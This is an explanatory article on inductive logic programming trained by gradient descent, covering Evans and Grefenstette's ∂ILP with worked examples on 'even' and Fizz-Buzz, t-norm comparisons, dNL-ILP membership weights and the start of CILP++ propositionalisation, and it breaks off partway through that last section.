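# Learning logical rules with neural networks: inductive logic programming trained by gradient descent

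## What are inductive logic programming and gradient training, and why combine them?

Inductive logic programming (ILP), a branch of machine learning founded by Stephen Muggleton in 1991, learns if-then rules about objects and the relations between them. Given labelled examples and known facts, it finds rules that account for the examples. Most machine learning stores data in tables, with one row per example, but ILP writes the facts, examples and rules as logical statements. This suits data such as family trees and molecules, where much of the information is in how things connect. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes an early use in drug design. In 1992, King and colleagues supplied facts about chemical structure, along with pairs of drugs in which one was more active than the other, and obtained rules that explain the difference in terms a chemist can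 check.

Neural networks instead learn by adjusting large numbers of weights in many small steps. Since about 2017, researchers have redesigned ILP so that this kind of training can find the rules. They hope to keep ILP's readable output and gain a neural network's tolerance of messy data.

### The "even" example

Evans and Grefenstette (2017) built ∂ILP, a rule learner trained by gradient descent, at DeepMind. In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, they test it on the small problem of learning which natural numbers are even, given only which number is zero and which number follows which.

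A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false of given objects. Here *zero* is a property of one number, and *succ* (for "successor") relates a number to the next one. An atom is a predicate applied to terms, and a term is either a particular object, such as 3, or a variable, such as X. So succ(X,Y) is an atom, and succ(2,3) is a ground atom, meaning that it contains no variables. The background knowledge consists of the facts that the learner has besides the labelled examples:

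    zero(0), succ(0,1), succ(1,2), ..., succ(9,10)

The positive examples are even(0), even(2) and so on up to even(10). The negative examples are even(1), even(3), even(5), even(7) and even(9).

A rule, or clause, has a head and a body, with an arrow between them. The head atom is true whenever all the body atoms are true. A set of rules read together is a logic program, and this one solves the problem:

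    even(X)    ← zero(X)
    even(X)    ← even(Y), succ2(Y,X)
    succ2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y)

In words, zero is even; a number is even if it is two more than an even number; and Y is two more than X if some Z is one more than X and one less than Y.

Forward chaining works out what such a program implies. It starts from the known facts and replaces the variables in each rule with particular objects in every possible way, which is called grounding. Wherever the whole body of a grounded rule is true, it adds the head as a new fact, and it repeats this until nothing new appears. The succ2 rule has three variables and there are eleven numbers, so it has 11³ = 1,331 groundings, of which only nine have a true body. The first round therefore adds succ2(0,2) through succ2(8,10), along with even(0) from the zero rule. The second round adds even(2), the third adds even(4), and so on until the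 sixth adds even(10). The seventh round adds nothing, so the procedure stops. It never derives that an odd number is even, and ILP usually treats whatever it cannot derive as false.

This toy problem is harder than it looks because its solution uses recursion and predicate invention. The second rule is recursive because *even* appears in both its head and its body. Without recursion, the learner would need separate rules for 2, 4, 6 and so on, and those rules would not extend to 12. The learner must also invent the predicate succ2, which neither the facts nor the examples mention. Both recursion and predicate invention have been difficult for ILP for decades, according to *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field's most recent decade. To invent a predicate, a system must decide how many arguments it takes and in what order, and most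 ILP systems do not attempt this.

The single rule even(X) ← even(Y), succ(Y,Z), succ(Z,X) would express the same thing without succ2. Evans and Grefenstette need the extra relation because they allow exactly two atoms in every rule body. Any longer rule can be split into two-atom rules by inventing predicates, so the restriction excludes no concept, but it does mean that some easy rules require invented predicates.

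### The formal problem

An ILP problem, as Evans and Grefenstette state it, consists of three sets of ground atoms: background knowledge B, positive examples P and negative examples N. A solution is a set of rules R such that

- B, R ⊨ γ for every atom γ in P, and
- B, R ⊭ γ for every atom γ in N.

The symbol ⊨ means "entails": B and R entail γ if γ is true in every situation in which B and R are true. For the kind of program above, B and R entail exactly the atoms that forward chaining reaches. Evans and Grefenstette also restrict the language to Datalog, in which terms cannot nest inside one another. This leaves finitely many ground atoms, so forward chaining always ends.

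Cropper and Dumančić call a program complete if it meets the positive condition and consistent if it meets the negative one. The zero rule alone is consistent but incomplete, because it yields only even(0). Adding the rule even(X) ← even(Y), succ(Y,X) makes every number even, so the program becomes complete but inconsistent.

The definition allows programs that don't generalize. A program that lists even(0), even(2) and so on up to even(10) satisfies both conditions but is useless for any larger number. Evans and Grefenstette prevent this by banning particular objects from learned rules, so that every rule must hold for all X, and they test the learned program on numbers above 10. The definition is also too strict, because one wrong label can rule out the correct program. Most systems therefore accept a program that entails many positive examples and few negative ones. Aleph, a classical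 ILP system, by default scores a set of rules by the number of positive examples it entails minus the number of negative ones.

### Why the number of programs explodes

Without restrictions there are infinitely many programs to consider, and mild restrictions do not help much. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) gives a formula for the maximum number of programs of a given size. As an example, we can apply it to the "even" problem with three variables, one or two atoms in a body, and at most three rules. Three variables can fill the two places of a relation in nine ways. Two predicates can appear in the head (even, succ2), which makes 18 possible heads. Four can appear in the body (zero, succ, even, succ2), which makes 36 possible body atoms and 36 + 630 = 666 possible bodies. There are therefore 18 × 666 = 11,988 possible rules, and about 287 billion programs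 of up to three rules.

The figure is an upper bound. It treats zero and even as if they took two arguments. Correcting this lowers the count to about 7.8 billion, and many of those programs differ only in their variable names. The main difficulty is how quickly the count grows. Under the same formula, allowing a fourth rule multiplies the total by roughly 3,000. Adding background relations also increases it, even when they are irrelevant to the task.

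The learner therefore needs a language bias, or template, which restricts the rules it may consider and is usually set by a person. Some systems list the predicates that may appear in a rule's head or body. Others use metarules, which fix the pattern of variables and leave the predicates blank. For example, the "chain" metarule P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), R(C,B) becomes the rule for succ2 when succ fills both blanks in the body. The templates in ∂ILP are looser and set how many extra variables a rule may have and whether its body may use the predicates being defined. In an example from Evans and Grefenstette with one known relation and one to learn, two templates generate 8 and 58 candidate rules, leaving only 8 × 58 = 464 possible programs.

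A template this effective may contain part of the answer. For "even", Evans and Grefenstette's template reserves two rules for the target and one for an invented relation with two arguments. A person had therefore decided before training that there would be a helper relation and what shape it would have. Evans and Grefenstette call the need for templates "the key weakness in existing ILP systems, ours included". They also tried generating templates automatically, one after another, which worked but required a massive amount of computation.

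### Learning by gradient, and why rules resist it

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, the designer first chooses a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases and the others stay fixed. If the slope for some weight is 2, lowering that weight by 0.01 cuts the loss by about 0.02. Training moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the slopes again, and repeats this thousands of times. Back-propagation computes all the slopes efficiently in one pass, working backwards from the loss through each step of the formula and multiplying slopes using the chain rule of calculus.

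None of this applies directly to the choice of rules. Some ILP systems pose the problem as a list of candidate rules, each with an on-off switch. With only the zero rule on, the "even" program gets five of the eleven examples wrong, since it misses 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Adding the recursive rule leaves the count at five, because there are no succ2 facts for that rule to use. Adding the succ2 rule without the recursive one also leaves it at five. With all three on, the count drops to zero. Each switch is either on or off, so there is no slope to compute, and you can't tell from the error count of a half-finished program that the solution is one switch away.

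The solution is to replace each switch with a weight that can take any value, and to let atoms be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. Evans and Grefenstette then use the standard cross-entropy loss. If the model gives an atom probability p of being true, the loss is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one. For a positive example, the loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. Small changes in the weights now change p, and therefore the loss, slightly. This gives the loss a gradient, though following it may not lead to the right program.

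### Earlier attempts

Researchers were trying to run logic on neural networks long before 2017. *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, a survey of the early work, traces one line of this research to 1994, when Hölldobler and Kalinke translated logic programs into networks that settle into a state satisfying the program. Their method covered propositional programs, whose rules contain no variables. Towell and Shavlik's KBANN, from the same year, also built propositional rules into a network but put more emphasis on training it afterwards. According to *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025), the CILP system combined Hölldobler and Kalinke's approach with back-propagation in 1999.

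First-order rules, the kind with variables, are much harder to fit into a network because one rule covers many groundings. Hölldobler, Kalinke and Störr proved in 1999 that for every program in a certain class, there is a recurrent network (one whose output feeds back into its input) that computes forward chaining to any desired precision. Evans and Grefenstette explain that the proof works by numbering the ground atoms 1, 2, 3 and so on, and representing a set of atoms as one real number, the sum of 4⁻ᵏ for each atom k in the set. The set of atoms 1 and 3 becomes 1/4 + 1/64 = 0.265625. One round of forward chaining is then a function from numbers to numbers, and a three-layer network can approximate any continuous function of that sort.

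The result is an existence proof, and its encoding is unusable in practice. Each atom takes up two binary digits, so an ordinary 64-bit floating-point number can hold fewer than thirty atoms. The "even" problem is small but has 264. Bader and others later found workable constructions; *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2017) credits Bader in 2009 with detailed methods for building networks to any given accuracy. A 2008 system by Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler could learn a program from examples, but it needed a hidden unit for every possible combination of atoms, and nobody knew how to extract the learned rules from its weights.

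Several systems between 2010 and 2016 came closer. Guillame-Bert and colleagues, and later Yang and colleagues, learned one first-order rule at a time using neural or differentiable methods. França and colleagues handled larger datasets by turning relational data into fixed lists of features. None of these systems could learn recursive rules, so none could have solved "even". Systems began to learn whole sets of explicit first-order rules by gradient descent, including recursive rules and invented predicates, in about 2017 with ∂ILP.

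### What the combination is supposed to bring

The argument for combining the two methods is that they have opposite weaknesses. Evans and Grefenstette point to neural networks that learn to add ten-digit numbers and may still manage twenty digits, but do badly at a hundred. A correct recursive rule works for numbers of any length, and ILP systems can sometimes find one from a handful of examples. However, Evans and Grefenstette argue that ILP is brittle. They claim three benefits for a learner that combines both methods.

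Their first argument is that gradient training tolerates noise. If someone mislabels 3 as even, the strict definition rules out the correct program, whereas a learner that minimises a loss can accept one bad example and keep the rule. The reasoning is sound, but they overstate the contrast with older systems. Most ILP systems had already relaxed the strict definition, and Cropper and Morel list two search-based learners, Aleph and ILASP3, as able to handle noise. Gradient training would be an advance in handling noise only if it coped with bad labels better than those systems do, or with less computation.

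The more distinctive potential benefit is learning from raw input. Traditional ILP needs someone to supply facts such as succ(2,3) as clean symbols. A differentiable rule learner can take its facts from an image classifier that gives a picture an 80 per cent chance of being a 2, and in principle the error signal can pass back through the rules and train the classifier too. In their main image experiments of 2017, however, Evans and Grefenstette trained the digit classifier beforehand and froze it.

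Readability is another benefit, and the one that bears most on whether anyone should trust such a system. The program that ∂ILP found for "even" has the same three rules as the one above, except that the invented relation is called *pred*. A reader has to work out that *pred* means "two more than", which is easy here but would be hard with a dozen invented relations that refer to one another. Evans and Grefenstette concede that large programs full of invented predicates are harder to read, but maintain that even these are easier to understand than a large array of numbers. They offer no test of this on human readers. Also, training produces weights spread over all the candidate rules, while the printed program keeps only the rules whose weight passes a threshold, so a person could understand every line of it and still be wrong about what the network computes.

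## How can gradient descent learn a first-order rule?

With on-off switches, the error count of a half-finished program gives no hint that the answer is close. ∂ILP gets around this by running all the candidate rules at once, each counted in proportion to a probability that training adjusts. The procedure has six steps:

1. Generate every rule that the template allows.
2. Give a weight to every pair of rules that could together define a predicate.
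3. Turn the weights into probabilities.
4. Starting from the background facts, run a fixed number of steps of forward chaining on partly true atoms.
5. Compare the results with the labels, using the cross-entropy loss.
6. Change the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and return to step 3.

Evans and Grefenstette's system has only a blend of all the candidate programs until training ends, when there is a single program. Their summary for general readers, which describes a system that revises a program whenever its outputs conflict with the data, is therefore slightly misleading.

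*Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) compares the parts of this setup with those of an ordinary neural network. The list of candidate rules corresponds to the architecture, and the choice of which rules to switch on corresponds to the weights. Forward chaining corresponds to the forward pass, the calculation that leads from input to output. ∂ILP lets the weights vary continuously, as they do in an ordinary network.

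### Listing the candidate rules

∂ILP generates its candidate rules mechanically. Besides the two-atom limit and the ban on particular objects, it limits each predicate to two arguments. It discards rules whose head contains a variable missing from the body, rules whose body repeats the head, and duplicates that differ only in the order of their body atoms.

The 8 and 58 candidates mentioned earlier come from a small problem that shows how this works. The background facts are p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(c,d). The predicate to learn is q(X,Y), which is true when a chain of p links leads from X to Y. The first template allows no extra variables and only p in the body. That gives four possible body atoms, p(X,X), p(X,Y), p(Y,X) and p(Y,Y), which form ten pairs if an atom may pair with itself. Two of those pairs mention only one of the head's variables, so eight rules remain. The second template allows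 one extra variable, Z, and requires q in the body. Applying the same exclusions leaves 41 rules that combine p with q and 17 that use q twice, which makes 58. The solution takes one rule from each list:

    q(X,Y) ← p(X,Y), p(X,Y)
    q(X,Y) ← p(X,Z), q(Z,Y)

The repeated atom in the first rule does not change the rule's meaning. It makes all rule bodies the same length, which simplifies the later arithmetic.

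∂ILP also requires that exactly two rules define each predicate. This excludes no programs, because if a predicate needs three rules, two of them can define an invented predicate instead, and the original predicate's second rule can call it. Like the limit on body length, though, this requirement means that programs need more invented predicates.

### A weight for every pair

For each predicate to be learned, ∂ILP keeps a table of weights, with a row for each candidate from the first template and a column for each candidate from the second. The table for q has 464 entries, one for each possible program. The weight W[j,k] can be any real number, and a standard function called softmax converts the whole table into probabilities:

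    P[j,k] = exp(W[j,k]) / (sum of exp(W) over all the entries in the table)

The results are all positive and add up to 1. They depend only on the differences between weights, so a pair whose weight is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. If all 464 weights were equal, each pair would have a probability of about 0.002. Evans and Grefenstette instead draw the starting weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

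Weighting each rule separately would need only 8 + 58 = 66 numbers instead of 464. Evans and Grefenstette tried that design first and reluctantly gave it up because it got stuck in local minima on harder tasks. Local minima are settings of the weights that no small change improves, even though better settings exist elsewhere. They attribute this to how the design combined two rules for the same predicate, which kept only the larger of the two weighted conclusions and lost information from the other rule. When each pair has its own weight, ∂ILP can instead add up the weighted conclusions of all the pairs, but the larger table uses a great deal of memory.

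### Forward chaining with partly true atoms

A valuation assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every ground atom. The first valuation gives 1 to each background fact and 0 to everything else. To apply a rule to a valuation, ∂ILP needs a numerical version of "and" for the two body atoms, and it multiplies their values. Several groundings may lead to the same conclusion through different values of the extra variable, and in that case ∂ILP takes the largest product. For the rule r(X,Y) ← p(X,Z), q(Z,Y), this gives

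    value of r(x,y) = maximum over z of  p(x,z) · q(z,y)

Evans and Grefenstette work through an example with two objects, a and b. The valuation gives p(a,a) = 1, p(a,b) = 0.9, q(a,a) = 0.1, q(b,a) = 0.2 and q(b,b) = 0.8, and every other atom has the value 0.

| Conclusion | Through Z = a | Through Z = b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(a,a) | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.18 |
| r(a,b) | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.72 |
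| r(b,a) | 0 × 0.1 = 0 | 0 × 0.2 = 0 | 0 |
| r(b,b) | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 | 0 |

With every value at 0 or 1, this calculation is ordinary forward chaining. With values in between, it also has a gradient. Raising q(b,a) by 0.01 raises r(a,a) by 0.009, and raising p(a,b) by 0.01 raises it by 0.002. A small change to p(a,a) or q(a,a) has no effect on r(a,a), because the maximum keeps only the route through b, which has a higher value than the route through a. The whole error signal therefore goes to one grounding.

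Before training, ∂ILP builds a table of the pairs of atoms that would justify each conclusion under each rule, so it does not have to match variables to objects during training. For r(a,a), the table lists p(a,a) with q(a,a), and p(a,b) with q(b,a). The succ2 rule, with eleven numbers, has 121 possible conclusions and eleven pairs for each, which gives the 1,331 groundings counted earlier. Applying a rule then takes only looking up values, multiplying them and picking the largest product.

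The rest of a forward-chaining step combines the rules. For each pair of candidates, ∂ILP applies both rules to the current valuation a and keeps the larger value for each atom. It then averages over the pairs, using their probabilities:

    b = sum over j,k of  P[j,k] · max( F_j(a), F_k(a) )

Here F_j(a) is the valuation that results from applying rule j to a. Finally, ∂ILP merges the new conclusions b with the old valuation a, atom by atom, using the probabilistic sum:

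    new a = a + b − a · b

The probabilistic sum, x + y − xy, is the probability that at least one of two independent events with probabilities x and y happens. For 0.5 and 0.4 it is 0.7, and it always lies between 0 and 1. Evans and Grefenstette first used the maximum here too, but found that it interfered with the gradients. As before, this is because the maximum passes the error signal only to the larger input. The probabilistic sum passes some of the signal to both inputs, with a slope of 1 − y for x and 1 − x for y. In their experiments, it did at least as well as the maximum on each of 20 small tasks.

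The probabilistic sum treats the old and new conclusions as independent, but they are not. Suppose a rule with probability 0.5 derives an atom directly from the background facts. The atom's value is 0.5 after one step, then rises to 0.75 and 0.875 as the same rule derives it again from the same facts. Evans and Grefenstette interpret these values as probabilities, yet the same evidence is counted again at every step. After 25 steps, a rule with a probability of only 0.1 would bring its conclusion to 0.93. A positive example could then look almost certain, leaving little gradient to raise the rule's probability.

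Purgał, Cerna and Kaliszyk (2022), in *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming in High-Dimensional Space*, re-implemented ∂ILP with 25 inference steps. In their own modified version, they went back to using the maximum instead of the probabilistic sum because, they say, the gradients become vanishingly small over many steps. They also changed how weights are assigned, so their results do not isolate the effect of using the maximum. *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming for Structured Examples* (2021) uses a smooth approximation of the maximum as a compromise, which lets some gradient through to every input. The probabilistic sum is probably the better choice for the short derivations that Evans and Grefenstette tested, and a poor one for long derivations.

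### Which "and" passes gradients best?

Multiplication is one of many ways to extend "and" to partial truth. Logicians call such a function a t-norm. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and returns another number in that range. The order and grouping of the inputs don't matter, raising an input never lowers the result, and combining x with 1 gives x. Evans and Grefenstette compared three t-norms. The last column of the table below gives the slope with respect to each input when the inputs are 0.3 and 0.4.

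| t-norm | Formula | 0.9 "and" 0.8 | 0.3 "and" 0.4 | Slopes at 0.3 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(x, y) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 and 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Product | x · y | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.4 and 0.3 |

The Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product t-norms all agree with ordinary "and" when the inputs are 0 or 1, but their gradients differ during training. The Gödel t-norm gives no gradient to the larger input. The Łukasiewicz t-norm gives no gradient to either input when they add up to less than 1, which is common early in training, when most conclusions have low values. Evans and Grefenstette expected the product to work best because it gives a gradient to both inputs.

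Their experiments mostly support this. They trained each version from 200 random starts on each of the 20 tasks, and the product matched or beat the other two on 19 of them. But eight of those were so easy that all three t-norms succeeded every time, which weakens the evidence. The product did worse only on Buzz (learning which numbers are divisible by 5), which it solved in 14 per cent of runs and the Gödel version solved in 35 per cent. The Łukasiewicz version never solved five of the tasks.

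The product also has a weakness, which van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) point out in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*. Its slope for one input equals the value of the other. If both inputs are 0.01, the conjunction is clearly false and both ought to rise, but both slopes are only 0.01. They call this "not a sensible learning strategy". They find the Gödel t-norm simple and effective but brittle, because a tiny change in the inputs can switch the entire gradient from one to the other. They studied networks trained to obey rules that a person has already written, so their analysis does not directly show which t-norm is best for finding rules.

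The weakness matters less for ∂ILP because the cross-entropy loss takes a logarithm. If the prediction for a positive example is x · y, the loss is −log x − log y, and its slope for x is −1/x, which does not depend on y. At x = 0.01 the slope is −100, so the signal is strongest where the atom is furthest from true. The factor y cancels exactly only when a single product determines the prediction, and the cancellation becomes weaker when other rules contribute. *logLTN* (2023) cites the analysis by van Krieken and colleagues as support for the product, and uses a version that adds logarithms instead of multiplying many small numbers.

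Some newer systems use operators other than the product. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) evaluates rule bodies with matrix operations that amount to the Łukasiewicz t-norm. For a body of n atoms, this has a nonzero gradient only if the values add up to more than n − 1. Four atoms at 0.7 each add up to 2.8, which is below 3, so none of them receives a gradient. In *ANDRE*, Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026) replace the fixed operators with trainable approximations of the minimum and maximum. They report that their system recovers correct rules from noisy data more reliably than earlier differentiable learners, but it also does without rule templates, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the operators.

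### One learning step by hand

The smallest possible example has one positive example, two candidate rules with weight 0, and one step of inference. The first rule derives the example and the second does not. (In ∂ILP proper, each candidate would be a pair of rules, but the arithmetic is the same.) Softmax gives both candidates a probability of 0.5, so the prediction is

    p = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

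and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693, using natural logarithms.

Back-propagation now works backwards from the loss. The slope of −log p is −1/p, which is −2 when p is 0.5. The slope of p is p(1 − p) = 0.25 for the first weight and −0.25 for the second, because softmax gives one candidate what it takes from the other. Multiplying along the chain gives the slope of the loss for each weight:

    first weight:   −2 × 0.25    = −0.5
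    second weight:  −2 × (−0.25) = +0.5

Training subtracts the slope times a step size called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights become 0.25 and −0.25. The new prediction is

    p = exp(0.25) / (exp(0.25) + exp(−0.25)) = 1.284 / 2.063 = 0.622

and the loss falls to 0.474. A second step brings the weights to about ±0.44 and the prediction to 0.706. The steps shrink as the prediction gets closer to 1.

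If both rules derived the example, the prediction would be 1 whatever the weights were, and both slopes would be zero. Positive examples can't separate a correct rule from one that is too general. In the "even" problem, only the negative examples count against the rule that makes every number even.

The same arithmetic shows how training can find several rules that are useless without one another, such as the three for "even". Let u be the probability of the pair that consists of the zero rule and the recursive rule, and let v be the probability of the succ2 rule. Ignoring all other candidates, the first step of inference gives even(0) the value u and succ2(0,2) the value v. The second step multiplies these values, and then multiplies the result by the probability of the recursive rule's pair, so that

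    even(2) = u · (u · v) = u²v

If u and v are both 0.1, the prediction for even(2) is only 0.001. But the loss is −2 log u − log v, and its slopes for the two weights are −1.8 and −0.9, which are steeper than those in the first example, so gradient descent raises both weights even though the program is far from working. In a real run, the other candidates also produce partial conclusions, and some of these push the weights in other directions, so training ends with a wrong program from many random starts.

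The full system uses RMSProp, a standard variant of gradient descent that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its slopes. Evans and Grefenstette set the learning rate to 0.5 and train for 6,000 steps. Each step uses a random sample of the examples, and this randomness helps training escape local minima. For some tasks they also supply several sets of facts and examples, such as two different graphs, so that a rule that exploits a peculiarity of one set fails on the others.

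### Reading off a program

After training, ∂ILP prints every rule whose probability is above 0.1, a threshold that Evans and Grefenstette describe as arbitrary. The exact figure hardly matters on clean data because, they report, nearly all the probability for each predicate ends up on a single pair of rules unless training gets stuck. The threshold matters more if the probability remains spread out. Up to nine pairs could then pass it, and a pair at 0.09 would be left out of the printed program but would still affect the network's predictions.

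In their re-implementation, Purgał and colleagues print the candidate with the highest weight instead of using a threshold, then check whether the result works as an ordinary logic program. On "even", 94 per cent of their ∂ILP runs predicted unseen numbers correctly when they kept the partial truth values, but only 70 per cent produced a correct program. In another 24 per cent, the printed rules were wrong even though the network's predictions were correct.

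When the printed program is correct, it can be far more general than the examples behind it. Evans and Grefenstette's best illustration comes from Fizz-Buzz, a children's game in which players count upwards, saying "Fizz" for multiples of 3 and "Buzz" for multiples of 5. To learn Fizz, ∂ILP received the zero and succ facts for the numbers 0 to 6. The positive examples were 0, 3 and 6, and the negative examples were 1, 2, 4 and 5. The template provided two invented predicates with two arguments each. One of the programs it found was

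    target(X)  ← zero(X)
    target(X)  ← target(Y), pred1(Y,X)
    pred1(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), pred2(Z,Y)
    pred2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y)

Here pred2(X,Y) means that Y is two more than X, and pred1(X,Y) means that Y is three more than X. Zero is therefore a Fizz number, and so is any number three above a Fizz number. Evans and Grefenstette tested the program on 7, 8 and 9, but anyone who can read it can verify that it works for numbers of any size.

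The guarantee applies to the printed program but not to the trained network. The template fixes the number of inference steps the network runs. The Fizz program derives target(0) in the first step, target(3) in the third and target(6) in the fourth. Each further multiple of 3 needs one more step, so target(300) takes 102 steps. An ordinary logic interpreter runs until it finishes, but the network would need a larger set of numbers and a higher step limit to derive target(300).

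Evans and Grefenstette contrast this with the neural network in Grus's *Fizz Buzz in Tensorflow* (2016), a comic account of a job interview. The network has one hidden layer and takes a number's binary digits as input. It trained on numbers from 100 to 1,024, and Evans and Grefenstette report that it failed to generalize to numbers below 100 on every run. They attribute the difference to ∂ILP's ban on mentioning particular objects in learned rules. Since ∂ILP can't express a rule about the number 6 alone, they call it "doomed to generalise". However, the ban only ensures that a rule applies to all numbers, not that the rule is correct.

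The comparison also leaves out how much the template contributed. Grus's network was given no information about the structure of the answer, whereas ∂ILP started with places for two helper relations of the right shape. Even so, ∂ILP found Fizz from only a minority of random starts. When Purgał and colleagues gave every predicate the same generic template, their version of ∂ILP never learned divisibility by 3. Their modified system, with 150 generic templates, succeeded in 91 per cent of runs. Gradient descent can therefore learn the rule without a tailored template, although the original system seems to have depended on one.

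The template also affects which concepts get invented. With a helper relation of two arguments, ∂ILP solves "even" by inventing "two more than". In another experiment, Evans and Grefenstette allowed a helper with only one argument, and ∂ILP invented a property that is recognizably "odd":

    target(X) ← zero(X)
    target(X) ← pred1(Y), succ(Y,X)
    pred1(X)  ← target(Y), succ(Y,X)

A number is even if it is zero or immediately follows an odd number, and odd if it immediately follows an even number. Both programs are correct and easy to read.

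What the system has learned can also be reused, because the program is explicit. For the Buzz task, Evans and Grefenstette added the invented relations from the Fizz program to the background facts. ∂ILP then had to invent only one more relation, "five more than", which it built by combining "three more than" with "two more than". This made the task easier, but a person had chosen the order of the tasks and which earlier results to pass on.

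### What gradient descent does not do

Some steps in ∂ILP are discrete and so not differentiable, including generating the candidate rules, building the lookup table that links body atoms to conclusions, and turning the background facts into the first valuation. These steps happen before training, so they do not block the error signal. Every operation between the weights and the loss has a usable slope. The maximum has no slope where its inputs are exactly equal, but software can use the slope from one side.

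Gradient descent therefore only chooses among rules already on the list. Training can raise a candidate's probability from 0.002 to nearly 1, but it cannot add a third atom to a rule's body, introduce another variable or create a helper relation that the template left out. It cannot learn a rule that is missing from the list because that rule has no weight to adjust.

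## Can rules be learned without listing every candidate?

A list of candidate rules grows quickly because every combination of body atoms is a separate entry. The main alternative gives each possible body atom its own weight, and training selects which atoms make up the body. With m possible atoms, a rule needs about m weights, however many atoms it includes.

*Inductive Logic Programming via Differentiable Deep Neural Logic Networks* (Payani and Fekri, 2019) illustrates the reduction in weights with a program for "less than". The program has two relations, *inc* (which relates a number to the next one) and *lt* (less than), and its rules may use three variables. Each relation therefore has nine possible body atoms, for a total of 18. ∂ILP, which weights whole rules, would choose among the 153 pairs of different atoms and could not consider a longer body. If bodies can be any length, there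 are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 of them, and 18 weights can represent any one. The paper's sorting task has 176 possible atoms, which form about 38 billion bodies of six atoms, yet one rule still needs only 176 weights. Gradient descent may still fail to find the right values for those weights.

### Membership weights

Payani and Fekri's system, dNL-ILP, attaches a membership weight m to each possible body atom. A weight of 1 puts the atom in the rule and a weight of 0 leaves it out. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the values of the atoms in one grounding, the value of the whole body is

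    AND(x) = product over i of  [ 1 − m_i · (1 − x_i) ]

When m is 1, the factor is just x, as in an ordinary product. When m is 0, the factor is 1 and the atom has no effect. A second formula, with membership weights of its own, combines the rules that share a head:

    OR(x) = 1 − product over i of  [ 1 − m_i · x_i ]

When every m is 1, this is the probabilistic sum. dNL-ILP keeps each m between 0 and 1 by multiplying an unrestricted weight w by a constant c and applying the sigmoid function, which gives m = 1/(1 + exp(−cw)).

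These formulas run inside the same kind of forward chaining as ∂ILP's, so recursion and invented predicates remain possible.

Even small memberships for unwanted atoms can greatly reduce the value of a rule's body. An example is the rule lt(A,B) ← lt(A,C), inc(C,B) with the grounding A = 0, C = 1, B = 2. Once the true "less than" facts are in place, five of the 18 possible atoms are true and 13 are false. If the two correct atoms have membership 1 and the rest have 0.1, each false atom contributes a factor of 0.9, and the body comes to 0.9¹³ = 0.25 instead of 1. With the unwanted memberships at 0.5, the body would be about 0.0001. The memberships therefore have to start near zero, and closer to zero when there are more atoms, or the network will derive almost nothing.

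The slope of the body's value with respect to m is −(1 − x) times all the other factors. This is zero for a true atom, so a positive example can remove false atoms from a body but can't add a missing one. Negative examples add missing atoms, since their loss falls when a false atom enters the body and blocks the conclusion. The gradient doesn't remove an atom that the rest of the body already implies, so the atom may stay in the rule. Payani and Fekri remove these redundant atoms after training by switching off each atom in turn and dropping it if the loss does not change.

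Given the numbers 0 to 6 and relations for zero, increment and addition, dNL-ILP learned to multiply:

    mul(A,B,C) ← zero(B), zero(C)
    mul(A,B,C) ← mul(A,D,E), inc(D,B), add(E,A,C)

In words, anything times zero is zero, and A times (D + 1) is A times D, plus A. ∂ILP cannot directly express this because it doesn't allow relations with three arguments or rule bodies with three atoms. On the sorting task, dNL-ILP found a recursive program that includes a six-atom rule.

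Payani and Fekri also tested dNL-ILP on four relational datasets, scoring each by the area under the precision-recall curve, which has a maximum of 1 and suits data with few positive examples. It scored 0.97 on Mutagenesis (which molecules cause mutations), 0.95 on Cora (which citations refer to the same paper) and 1.00 on the film database IMDB. Without recursion, its IMDB score fell to 0.76. On UW-CSE, where the task is to predict who advises whom in a university department, it scored only 0.51, while a boosted version of Markov logic networks, an older statistical method, scored 0.91. Payani and Fekri suggest that the low score is partly due to the large excess of negative examples.

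A person still decides how many rules a predicate may have, how many extra variables each rule may use and how many inference steps to run. Each extra variable multiplies the number of groundings. The multiplication task allows five variables per rule, so even seven numbers produce 7⁵ = 16,807 groundings. Membership weights shorten the list of rules but not the list of groundings.

### Turning relations into a table

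Other systems avoid forward chaining during training by first converting the relational data into a table of true-or-false features, a step called propositionalisation, and then training a network on the rows.

CILP++ is the forerunner of the systems described here. França, Zaverucha and d'Avila Garcez (2013), in *Fast relational learning using bottom clause propositionalization with artificial neural networks*, explain it with a family that has three known facts: mother(mom1,daughter1), wife(daughter1,husband1) and wife(daughter2,husband2). For each labelled example, CILP++ builds a bottom clause, which is the most specific rule that the facts and the language bias support. The positive example motherInLaw(mom1,husband1) yields

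    motherInLaw(A,B) ← mother(A,C), wife(C,B)

The negative example motherInLaw(daughter1,husband2) yields a clause with only wife(A,C) in its body. Each distinct body atom becomes a column:

| Example | mother(A,C) | wife(C,B) | wife(A,C) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| motherInLaw(mom1,husband1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | positive |
| motherInLaw(daughter1,husband2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | negative |

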